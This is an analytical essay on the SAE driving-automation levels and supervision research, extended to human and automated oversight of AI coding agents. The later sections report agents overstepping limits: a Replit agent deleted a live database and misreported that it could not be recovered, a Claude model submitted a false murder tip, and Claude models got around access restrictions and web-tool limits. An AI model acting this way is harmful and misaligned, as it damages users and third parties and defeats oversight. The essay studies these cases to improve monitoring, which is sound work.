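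In 2022, IIHS published a survey of about 600 people who regularly used one of three Level 2 features. It found that 53% of Super Cruise users, 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of users of Nissan's ProPILOT Assist were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving. Names alone can't explain these differences, because the features also work differently. General Motors designed Super Cruise for hands-free use, with a camera that checks whether the driver is watching the road. For years Tesla relied on a sensor in the steering wheel, and Wendling pointed out that owners could defeat it by hanging a weight from the wheel. The cars may also attract different kinds of drivers.

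Neither study rules out the possibility that the levels misled people. Comparing Level 2 features can show differences between them, but it can't detect a misunderstanding that the level encourages equally in all of them. To detect that, researchers would have to describe the same feature to two groups and tell only one group its level.

Officials have acted against the names carmakers use for driver-assistance features. A California law in force since 2023 bars carmakers and dealers from giving a partial driving automation feature a name that would lead a reasonable person to think the car was autonomous. In December 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted a judge's finding that Tesla's use of "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading. The department decided not to suspend Tesla's licences after the company stopped using "Autopilot" in its marketing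 in California. In April 2025, after a fatal crash involving a Xiaomi car, China's industry ministry told carmakers not to use terms such as "autonomous driving" and "smart driving" to advertise driver-assistance features.

Such rules can remove a misleading word, but officials also need a way to describe what the driver still has to do. SAE's terms are one option. The California law covers "partial driving automation", which was SAE's name for Level 2.

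### Does the ladder itself mislead?

Stayton and Stilgoe, social researchers who spent three years interviewing and working with developers of self-driving vehicles, think the levels mislead people. In an article for *Technology and Society*, they argue that numbered levels make automation seem to increase steadily, replace human work as it goes, and end with no humans left in the system. Because the levels go in only one direction, people come to assume that more autonomy is better.

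Stayton and Stilgoe argue that the levels hide what matters most about a vehicle, which is the conditions in which it works. Waymo's cars on public roads in Arizona and the slow shuttles at Heathrow Airport both counted as Level 4, though they had little in common. The levels also gave engineers a poor idea of how hard each system would be to build. Level 3 may be harder than Level 4, because it relies on someone who has stopped paying attention to take over again. Stayton and Stilgoe report that people in the field commonly describe this as a surprise, which suggests they expected the difficulty to rise with the level.

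The standard's history gives their argument some support. The German scheme that SAE adapted had no category for a car that could drive itself anywhere, in any conditions. SAE added one at the top, Level 5, and many people have since treated it as the obvious goal. John Krafcik, then head of Waymo, said in 2018 that the industry might never reach it.

Stayton and Stilgoe go further and call an unconditional category nonsensical, since a car that could drive in Phoenix would fail in Rome or New Delhi. This criticism of SAE's definition is unfair because a Level 5 feature has to work only within its own region of the world, and it may stop in a blizzard that would also stop a competent human driver.

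Writers often treat the levels as a ladder. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), in *SAE Levels of Driving Automation*, describes automation as increasing "on a gradient", although it also explains the division between Levels 2 and 3. The Next Web (2021) compared the word "level" to the stages of a video game, which players complete in order until they win. Similarly, the headline of Božović (2026), *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*, goes on to ask how a car could reach Level 5. These examples don't show that reading such articles leads drivers to trust a car too much, and Stayton and Stilgoe didn't measure whether it does.

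Koopman's objection is more practical. After years of explaining the levels, Koopman still met technologists, journalists and regulators who misunderstood them, and concluded that they were "hopeless for general public education". Koopman had tried to write a reasonably accessible summary for the public and couldn't. Koopman also cited J.D. Power's question as evidence, reasoning that if a team with expertise in surveys, vehicle technology and consumer education could get the terms wrong, ordinary drivers had little chance of getting them right.

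That may be too pessimistic. *Driving Automation Definitions*, an online guide, describes most levels in a few words. At Level 2, for example, "You're driving, but you're assisted with both steering and speed", while at Level 3 you aren't driving but must drive if prompted to maintain safety. Level 4 takes more explaining because it covers both cars that people can drive and cars that they can't. Someone would have to test whether drivers understand this version better.

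Koopman also describes a "level two loophole", in which a company testing Level 3, 4 or 5 technology on public roads can try to avoid regulation by claiming that the car is only at Level 2 because a human is supervising it. But under the 2021 text of J3016, a feature that the manufacturer intends to be Level 4 remains Level 4 during tests, even if a test driver has to supervise it constantly. However, J3016 is voluntary, and the company itself declares which level it intends.

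Stayton and Stilgoe, by contrast, argue that a test car that needs a backup driver is in practice no higher than Level 3, whatever its developer hopes to achieve later, and that calling it Level 4 obscures the risks of relying on that driver. The levels can therefore mislead people about risk. A Level 2 car on sale and a Level 4 prototype may both crash if the human looks away, but people could take the higher number to mean that nobody needs to watch.

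### SAE's reply

SAE usually answers complaints about public confusion by saying that J3016 is for engineers. Wendling said that it was "not really aimed at the general public", and that anyone who wants to understand how its definitions fit together has to be "a geek". SAE has a simplified chart for everyone else, and Wendling said SAE had received few complaints about it.

SAE promoted the levels to the public from the beginning, which weakens this answer. OEM Off-Highway's *Automated driving levels of driving automation are defined in new SAE International*, an announcement of the original standard, promised to eliminate confusion and educate "a wider community" about the driver's role. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019) introduced a chart meant to make the levels clearer to consumers. The 2021 text of the standard lists media and public discourse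 among the fields in which it should be useful.

When the interviewers asked about a symbol for the window stickers on new cars, Wendling said the committee had worked hard on a graphic version of the levels but had found no correct way to depict the task of detecting and responding to objects and events. That task passes from driver to car between Level 2 and Level 3, so a sticker without it would leave out the most important thing for a buyer to know.

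SAE's better defence is that J3016 gave people a shared vocabulary. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), an SAE report for J3016's tenth anniversary, credits the standard with giving engineers common terms and later with recognising the human roles in driving automation. Wendling similarly said that people couldn't even have these arguments about J3016 without the language it gave them. This seems right. Koopman used SAE's definitions to find the fault in J.D. Power's question, and without them it would be hard to say exactly why a name like Autopilot is misleading.

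### "Level 2+" and the new wording

Suppliers have also invented their own level, "Level 2+" or "Level 2-Plus", for advanced features that still require the driver to watch the road. The label has no agreed meaning. Liza Dixon, a human-machine interaction researcher quoted by The Next Web, pointed out that readers could take "L2+" to mean either Level 2 and higher or an advanced form of Level 2.

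Suppliers had good reason to want a label like "2+", because Level 2 covers both a basic system that keeps a car in its lane at a steady speed and Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving. But "2+" also suggests that the car is partway to Level 3 and that the driver can therefore pay less attention. SAE forbids fractional levels because each level is supposed to make clear what the driver does and what the system does. Wendling insisted that there were "no in-betweens". Even if a feature handles everything except when it makes a mistake, the driver still has to pay attention all the time.

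A Level 2 feature can gradually become less likely to miss a hazard, but the driver's duty to watch the road stays the same. The term "Level 2+" obscures this because it makes better technology sound like progress towards permission to look away.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (September 2026) now uses longer descriptions in place of short names such as "partial", "conditional" and "high" automation, which sounded like amounts of the same thing. The descriptions of Levels 1 and 2 differ only in whether the feature supports steering "OR" speed or steering "AND" speed, and both include the words "continual driver supervision necessary". Level 3 is automated driving under defined conditions, and a human is needed after "an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

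SAE made the change "to improve understanding of the differences among levels", which is hard to reconcile with the view that only engineers need to understand them. The new descriptions make the driver's duty easy to see and show that the step from Level 1 to Level 2 is small. But they can't help someone who sees only the number, because SAE has kept the 0 to 5 numbering.

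## Does crash risk rise steadily with the driving level?

The evidence so far suggests that crash risk does not rise steadily with the driving level. If it did, cars with no driver would be the most dangerous. Waymo's driverless cars seem to injure people less often than human drivers do, while American regulators have found serious problems in cars that do most of the driving but need a person to supervise.

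### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why it can be hard to share a job with a machine. In the industrial plants and aircraft flight decks it discussed, engineers automated what they could and left the rest to the operator, who usually had to watch the machine and take over when something went wrong.

The operator therefore has to handle the hardest moments with little practice. Manual skills fade without use, so someone who has spent months monitoring a plant may handle its controls like a beginner. Yet a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, and that takes more skill than normal running. The operator also needs to know what the plant has been doing. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but an operator who has to act within seconds has no time to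 catch up.

Watching is hard too. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

A more reliable machine makes these problems worse because the operator gets less practice and has less reason to monitor it. Failures become rarer, but the operator handles each one less well. Overall risk could therefore rise or fall as automation improves, and Bainbridge had no measurements to show which effect was larger.

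### Do people cope worse when better automation fails?

Researchers later named this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them co-wrote. It combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The main measures were how well people performed while the automation worked and after it failed, their workload, and their situation awareness, meaning how well they knew what was going on.

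The meta-analysis used a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always improves as automation increases and −1 if it always gets worse. People with more automation tended to perform better while it worked and worse once it failed. Both patterns were stronger in six experiments that crossed the boundary between automation that analyses information and automation that selects an action. A hospital would cross that boundary by moving from software that diagnoses a patient to software that also recommends a treatment.

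| Performance | All experiments with data | Experiments that crossed the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| While the automation works | +0.51 | +0.68 |
| After it breaks down | −0.34 | −0.90 |

One explanation is that people stay aware of a situation by choosing what to do about it. If so, the step where the system takes over that choice matters much more than the others, and evenly spaced levels would hide this.

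The evidence for the boundary is thin, though. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the same group of researchers ran both. They also looked for the boundary after seeing the results. A rank correlation shows how consistently performance gets worse, not how much, so a correlation of −0.90 doesn't mean performance fell nearly three times as much as it did with one of −0.34.

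In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning object that 14 of the 18 experiments tested only students. The few with professionals showed little sign of the trade-off. In one, air traffic controllers did equally well on every measure whether they had more automation or less. Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that automation can be ranked in levels. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had set strict levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped the levels. Pilots switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in different combinations, which don't fit a single ranking.

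Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale simulator. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, and the crews handled failures no worse at higher degrees.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the software itself fails, but these crews had to deal with a stuck valve while the software that guided them through their procedures kept working. Good software might well help people deal with a stuck valve. Wickens and colleagues also point out that the crews' own ratings suggested that more automation left them more out of touch. This seems a fair criticism of the experiment, but it doesn't answer the complaint about students, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question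 remains open for real workplaces.

### How quickly can a driver take over?

Level 3 depends on a successful handover from car to driver. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases, in which average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. A car at 120 km/h travels about 90 metres in 2.72 seconds.

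Takeover time is measured until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes, but the driver may not yet have the car under control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) found in simulator experiments that drivers needed eight to ten seconds to steady their steering and speed. At 120 km/h, a car travels around 300 metres in that time.

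Some drivers are also much slower than the mean. Researchers often give distracted drivers seven seconds' warning, but Liang and colleagues cite evidence that this may be too short for most people in real conditions. More warning helps only up to a point, because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. Researchers' recommendations range from 5 to 15 seconds.

Takeovers have no standard error rate. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators of takeover quality, including braking force, distance from other vehicles and the driver's heart rate. *Systematic review and meta analysis of take over time from automated driving* combines 51 studies at Levels 2 and 3. In its results, faster takeovers were associated with harder braking and swerving, and with moderately more crashes. Drivers who react fastest may be panicking.

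Some cars give drivers far less warning than they get in the experiments. In the road tests in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars prompted the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. A driver who waited for the prompt would have had almost no chance of responding in time.

### What investigators found about Tesla's Autopilot

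Autopilot is a Level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, investigated whether drivers actually did. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers about 2 million cars and 956 reported crashes. NHTSA set aside 489 of the crashes, for example because the data were too poor or another vehicle was at fault. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

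- In 211, the Tesla hit something in front of it that an attentive driver could have avoided or hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road in slippery conditions.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering, apparently by accident.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before impact in the 109 frontal crashes where investigators could determine this. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for at least ten in 19 of those 59. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents where investigators could see how the driver responded, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

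These drivers had passed the car's attention checks. Like Bainbridge's operators with their logs, they could do the required task without paying attention to what mattered.

NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems and called Tesla "an industry outlier". Autopilot did a lot of the driving but did little to check on the driver. When drivers tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then turned off automatic steering, whereas other systems let them steer and then resumed. The Level 2 label can therefore cover systems that differ greatly in how well they keep the driver involved.

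Tesla recalled the cars in December 2023 to strengthen the warnings. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened another into whether the changes worked.

NHTSA has since turned to Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced software, which also requires supervision. In October 2025 it began examining 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights, in a fleet of 2.88 million cars. Xinhua's *US to Investigate Nearly 2.9 Million "Full Self-Driving" Tesla Cars* reports 14 crashes and 23 injuries. A separate inquiry concerns nine crashes in sun glare, fog or dust, one of them fatal. By July 2026 it had reached the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall, according to Kuai Keji's *NHTSA Presses Tesla to Hand Over "Radar Saves Us" Document* (2026). NHTSA (2026) closed another Tesla inquiry, into sudden braking, because the hazard was low and reports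 had fallen from 45 in 2024 to 19 in 2025.

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) has since described two deaths in crashes where Teslas had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) added three more fatal cases in November. Tesla redacted the reasons for the two stops, and a report that the software was on doesn't establish that it caused a crash.

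Crash records also can't show how most drivers behave, because they leave out attentive drivers who didn't crash. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe earlier research on driver behavior as mixed, with only some studies finding that drivers looked away from the road much more with partial automation.

### How safe are cars without a driver?

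Waymo's robotaxis operate at Level 4, with nobody at the wheel. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026). Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so even this many miles provide weaker evidence about fatal crashes.

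On 11 November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions, but it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time in 2026. It continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of them with no fix yet, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (November 2026).

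The cars stayed at Level 4 throughout, although the roads they could use changed considerably. A good record on city streets doesn't show that they are equally safe on freeways.

Waymo's record may not be typical of Level 4 either. Tesla now runs about 1,000 robotaxis, by NHTSA's estimate. In *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), NHTSA opened a review of a petition alleging that the robotaxis speed past schools. The petition included three videos, and NHTSA listed no crashes.

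### Why the levels are hard to compare

Comparing Waymo's figure with a crash rate for Tesla's Level 2 systems would not isolate the effect of the driving level, because the two companies' figures differ in too many other ways.

| | Tesla's Level 2 systems | Waymo's Level 4 service |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Wherever owners choose to use them | City streets, and some freeways until November 2026 |
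| Cars | Millions of private cars | A fleet that the company runs |
| Crashes in the company's published figures | Mostly those that set off airbags or similar devices | Those that injure someone |
| Main weakness in the data | Tesla doesn't hear about every crash | Waymo did the analysis itself |

Crash counts depend heavily on how a crash is defined. NHTSA found that airbags go off in only 18% of the crashes reported to American police, so a count based on airbags misses most of them. Tesla can also miss a severe crash if the car has no mobile signal or the impact breaks its antenna.

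Reporting can distort comparisons within Level 2 as well. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company automatically, while most of the other manufacturers NHTSA asked rely mainly on customers to report crashes. Tesla could therefore know of more crashes than a rival with the same true crash rate. NHTSA allowed for this by looking at how crashes happened instead of just counting them. This identified a defect but didn't produce a crash rate for Level 2.

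Much of the evidence on Level 3 comes from simulators, and Liang and colleagues note that takeover times in real cars can differ substantially from those measured in simulators.

### Is the middle of the ladder the most dangerous part?

Crash risk may not rise steadily with the driving level. At Level 2 the driver has to supervise a system that seldom needs help, and at Level 3 a driver who has stopped watching may have to take over within seconds. Bainbridge's argument, the takeover studies and NHTSA's findings all suggest that people do both jobs badly. At Level 4 the car no longer depends on a driver to do either.

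But nobody has shown that Level 2 cars crash more than the same drivers would on the same roads without assistance. The software might prevent more crashes than inattentive drivers cause. The evidence better supports a weaker conclusion, that risk need not rise with the level. If Waymo's figure is roughly right, a Level 4 service can cause fewer injuries than ordinary human driving, which is near the bottom of the scale.

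Risk can be lower in products at a higher level and still increase when a company moves one particular product up a level. Waymo's cars are different machines from the Level 2 cars on sale, built to manage without a driver. If Tesla told the owners of its Level 2 cars that they could sleep at the wheel, risk would probably rise sharply.

Someone who expects risk to grow steadily with the driving level might concentrate on driverless cars and pay too little attention to supervised ones. That expectation is behind the "level two loophole" that Koopman described. Or they might see Waymo's record and conclude that less supervision is safer in general.

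### How far does this apply to software agents?

Bainbridge's account of supervision applies fairly directly to AI agents. The blog post *AI and the ironies of automation* uses it to discuss office work that AI agents do while a person monitors them. Someone who approves a coding agent's commands all day can lose concentration, and may also lose the skill to spot a bad command. Bainbridge also pointed out that a person can't check a computer's decisions in real time if the computer makes them faster and takes more into account. The person could keep up only if the computer worked at their pace, which may give up much of the benefit of using it.

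Time pressure is often less of a problem for AI agents than for cars. A car at motorway speed can't wait while its driver works out what is happening, but a coding agent can usually stop before a risky command and wait hours for a person to review it. This makes a system that asks for help safer in software than on the road, provided that the agent recognises when to ask and the person reads the request properly.

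On the other hand, an AI agent usually has nobody watching it continuously with a hand near the controls, as a driver would. An agent can also act in many places at once. A car crash mostly harms people nearby, whereas an agent with access to a company's cloud account could delete data on hundreds of machines before anyone noticed. Driverless cars have a milder version of this problem, since every car in a fleet can run the same faulty software. Several of Waymo's cars made the same mistake at the construction closure.

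The most important difference between cars and AI agents is how they reach the higher levels. Waymo had to develop a car that could drive without supervision, and California can bar it from freeways. A developer can give a coding agent more autonomy by changing one setting, without making the agent any more reliable. The low injury rate of Waymo's cars therefore gives little reason to expect agents at the highest autonomy levels to be similarly safe.

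## Does risk jump when people stop supervising an AI agent?

How much risk rises when supervision ends depends on how many harmful actions people were stopping. Risk rises sharply if a careful reviewer was catching nearly all of them, but changes little if the reviewer was approving everything without reading it. In the largest experiment on this, people approving a coding agent's commands missed most of the dangerous ones.

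### How much difference does a reviewer make?

Suppose the payment service's coding agent takes 5,000 actions a day and one in every thousand is a harmful error, so it makes five harmful errors a day. The catch rate, c, is the share of these errors that a human supervisor stops before they take effect. With supervision, 5 × (1 − c) errors get through each day. Without it, all five do, so removing supervision multiplies harm by 1/(1 − c).

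| Catch rate | Errors that get through each day | Harm after supervision ends, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.25 | 20 times as much |
| 80% | 1 | 5 times as much |
| 20% | 4 | 1.25 times as much |
| 0% | 5 | The same |

Now suppose a developer who used to catch 95% of the errors gets bored, starts clicking "approve" after a glance, and catches only 20%. Harm rises sixteenfold, from 0.25 uncaught errors a day to 4. When the developer then turns the approval prompts off, harm rises by only another quarter, from 4 to 5. But the agent's autonomy level stays the same during the sixteenfold rise, because a person is still approving every action, and goes up only when the prompts are turned off.

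Harm does not jump at any particular catch rate. Each percentage point lost adds 0.05 errors a day, whether the rate falls from 95% to 94% or from 20% to 19%. But the first drop raises total harm by a fifth, and the second by about 1%. Turning off the prompts changes the rules suddenly, but it causes a sudden change in harm only if someone was reading the prompts.

Many companies choose a middle option and require approval only for risky actions. Reviewing all 5,000 actions in an eight-hour day would give the developer about six seconds for each. If software instead picks out the 50 riskiest-looking actions, and these include four of the five errors, the developer has almost ten minutes for each and catches 90% of those four errors. About 1.4 errors a day then get through, compared with 4 when the developer was clicking through everything, so the agent does less harm even though it has more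 autonomy. This works only if the software picks the right actions. If the 50 included just one of the five errors, about 4.1 would get through.

With the prompts off, the agent may still log its actions. Even if someone reads the log every evening, the catch rate is zero because the actions have already taken effect, but the reader can still limit the damage.

### How many dangerous commands do people catch?

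Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts and says this led to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later acceptance rate of 97%.

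High approval rates are weak evidence of carelessness. If only one action in a thousand is harmful, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, so they read at least some of what it shows them, although a plan gives them more to disagree with than a single action does.

Anthropic's experiment is more informative. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

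If human reviewers caught 13.6% of the coding agent's five daily errors, 4.3 would get through, and ending review would raise harm by only 16%. If they caught 5%, ending review would raise harm by about 5%.

The true catch rate for developers could be higher, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a developer whose company depends on the database. It could be lower, because the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and real mistakes are often less obvious than the commands in the study. Anthropic also published the result to support a change to its own product. Still, 13.6% is so far below 95% that it would be unwise to assume, without testing, that a human approver catches most errors.

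### How do people supervise agents in practice?

People tend to give up manual approval gradually. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those who had used it around 750 times. Claude Code's longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew steadily, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, with no sudden increases when new models came out.

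But the smooth curve is an average over many users. In any one session, a person has either switched on full automatic approval or not. A gradual rise across the population can therefore consist of thousands of abrupt changes, some of which may matter a lot to the people who make them.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. The Decoder, a technology news site, instead stressed that experienced users "don't intervene much more often" although they give the agent more freedom.

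We can't infer much about the catch rate from either reading, because people interrupt for many reasons. They most often did so to supply missing technical information or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't show how many interruptions prevented harm.

Users can also give up supervision one rule at a time. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had created rules that let the agent run some commands without asking for approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python. Because the agent can write the program itself, this is close to allowing everything. Someone with such a rule may still see approval requests for other commands and feel in control.

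Anthropic also looked at nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. So people seem to supervise complex tasks less, even though mistakes there may be harder to spot. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes labeled a person as involved when no one was.

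### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but some actions can't be undone. Anthropic put the share of irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, at 0.8%. For the coding agent that would be 40 actions a day, few enough for someone to read properly. If errors are as common among these as elsewhere, the reviewer would see one about every 25 working days. That is tedious work, and the reviewer's attention may drift, as a driver's can in a partly automated car.

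Harm also depends on how long an error lasts. Suppose each of the five daily errors leaves a customer's records open to strangers until somebody notices. If someone reads the log every evening, at most five sets of records are exposed at once, but if errors go unnoticed for 72 days, the number reaches 360. The catch rate is zero in both cases, and both agents could be at Level 5 on the scale of user roles, where the user is an observer who can read the logs but doesn't have to.

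Delays of this length do occur. A letter to Anthropic from the office of US Representative Casar concerns cybersecurity incidents during the company's tests of its models. The first of them dates from April 2026, and about three months passed before anyone noticed it. The company started going through its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

Many copies of an agent can make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same coding agent, and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of deleting a database each day. If the copies fail independently, about one company loses a database each day. If a shared fault makes them all fail together, all 1,000 companies lose a database on the same day, about once every three years. The average number of losses is the same, but simultaneous losses would be far harder to recover from.

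Models do repeat their mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked a model called Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The runs all used the same task, so they don't show how often the model would misbehave on other tasks.

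Finally, an agent might behave differently when nobody is watching. The multiplier 1/(1 − c) holds only if the agent makes errors at the same rate with and without supervision. If the coding agent made four times as many errors unsupervised, ending a review process that catches 20% of them would multiply harm by 5 instead of 1.25. Even a supervisor who caught nothing would then be useful, and risk could change abruptly when supervision ended.

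In its review of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic edited the record of one run to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. This doesn't settle whether risk jumps when supervision stops, because it doesn't show whether the model would have stopped if it had expected a person to see each action.

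### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. Nolan (2025) reported in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. According to SFist (2025), Lemkin had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

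The agent was nominally under close supervision, since every change required Lemkin's consent. But this requirement was only an instruction to the agent, and the software let it delete the database without his consent. Lemkin thought he was the agent's approver, but the agent could act as freely as if he were only an observer. The catch rate for this action was zero, and no change in settings had alerted Lemkin to that.

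No alarm went off either. Lemkin found the damage when he returned to the project, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog. Tom's Hardware reports that he found it on the project's ninth day.

The agent then wrongly said that recovery was impossible, and Lemkin seems to have believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's introductory guide described a way to return a project to an earlier state, including its database, and Replit did recover the data. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer and started again, the loss would have become permanent. A supervisor who notices harm late also needs a way to find out about it without relying on the agent that caused it.

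### The false police tip

A year later, on 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. One page was a Philadelphia police site that asks the public for information about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, though the site had given no description, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) notes.

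Nobody had to approve the model's actions. People supervised it only through written instructions beforehand and a log afterwards. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions". A person would probably call a false murder tip destructive, but a supervisor who only checked the model's actions against the list might still have allowed it.

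The log recorded what happened, but Anthropic didn't find the tip there until 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic took another nine days to tell the police, who called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that the police had not known about the tip because their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it.

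A spam filter unrelated to Anthropic's test prevented most of the harm. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have misdirected a murder inquiry for weeks. No reviewer left and no setting changed in this case. The delay was long because nobody had checked the existing log for this kind of behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip along with other cases. In those cases, Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

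It responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. Unlike asking a person to approve each action, this remedy doesn't depend on supervisors paying attention, because a model that can't reach the police website can't send it a false tip.

### Can automated checks replace human ones?

Many developers think supervision can be adjusted to suit each action. Cursor, the maker of another coding tool, describes "a continuum from low-stakes to high-stakes actions" and uses a second AI agent to judge where each action belongs on it before the action runs. Anthropic argues that rules requiring human approval of every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits".

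Anthropic's version is called auto mode. Claude Code can freely read files and edit those inside its project, since a developer can undo the edits. A second model checks most other actions, such as running commands, against the user's request. It makes a quick decision first and reasons at more length only if that decision is to block the action. If the second model blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user goes back to approving actions by hand.

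Anthropic can make the check stricter or more lenient. With the quick decision alone, the check missed 6.6% of a set of real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, and it blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. With the longer reasoning added, it missed 17% but blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions. If these rates applied to all of the coding agent's 5,000 daily actions, the stricter setting would let through 0.33 errors a day and raise about 425 false alarms. The more lenient setting, which Anthropic chose, would let through 0.85 errors a day and raise about 20 false alarms.

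In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, auto mode blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that auto mode had allowed, so using both together would have raised the share caught to only 89.6%.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. That comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

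The case for replacing human review is weaker where the reviewer is careful. If the developer misses only 5% of errors, a check that misses 17% would more than triple the number that get through. The 17% figure comes from just 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic itself calls the switch "arguably a regression" for people who review every action carefully, and it still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

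An automated check can also bring back the problem of shared errors. If a thousand companies use the same check, it may have the same blind spot in all of them, whereas a thousand tired developers will miss different things on different days. But the check's maker can correct the blind spot for everyone, which nobody can do for tired developers. After the safety company Apollo Research attacked auto mode in tests and Anthropic strengthened it, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

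On 14 August 2026 Anthropic started making auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its paid Claude Code plans. A company can therefore change the agent's autonomy level for many people at once, even though each of them might have changed it gradually. If the experiment is a good guide, this made most of them safer. The coding agent would go from 4.3 errors a day under an inattentive approver to 0.55 under auto mode, even though its autonomy increased.

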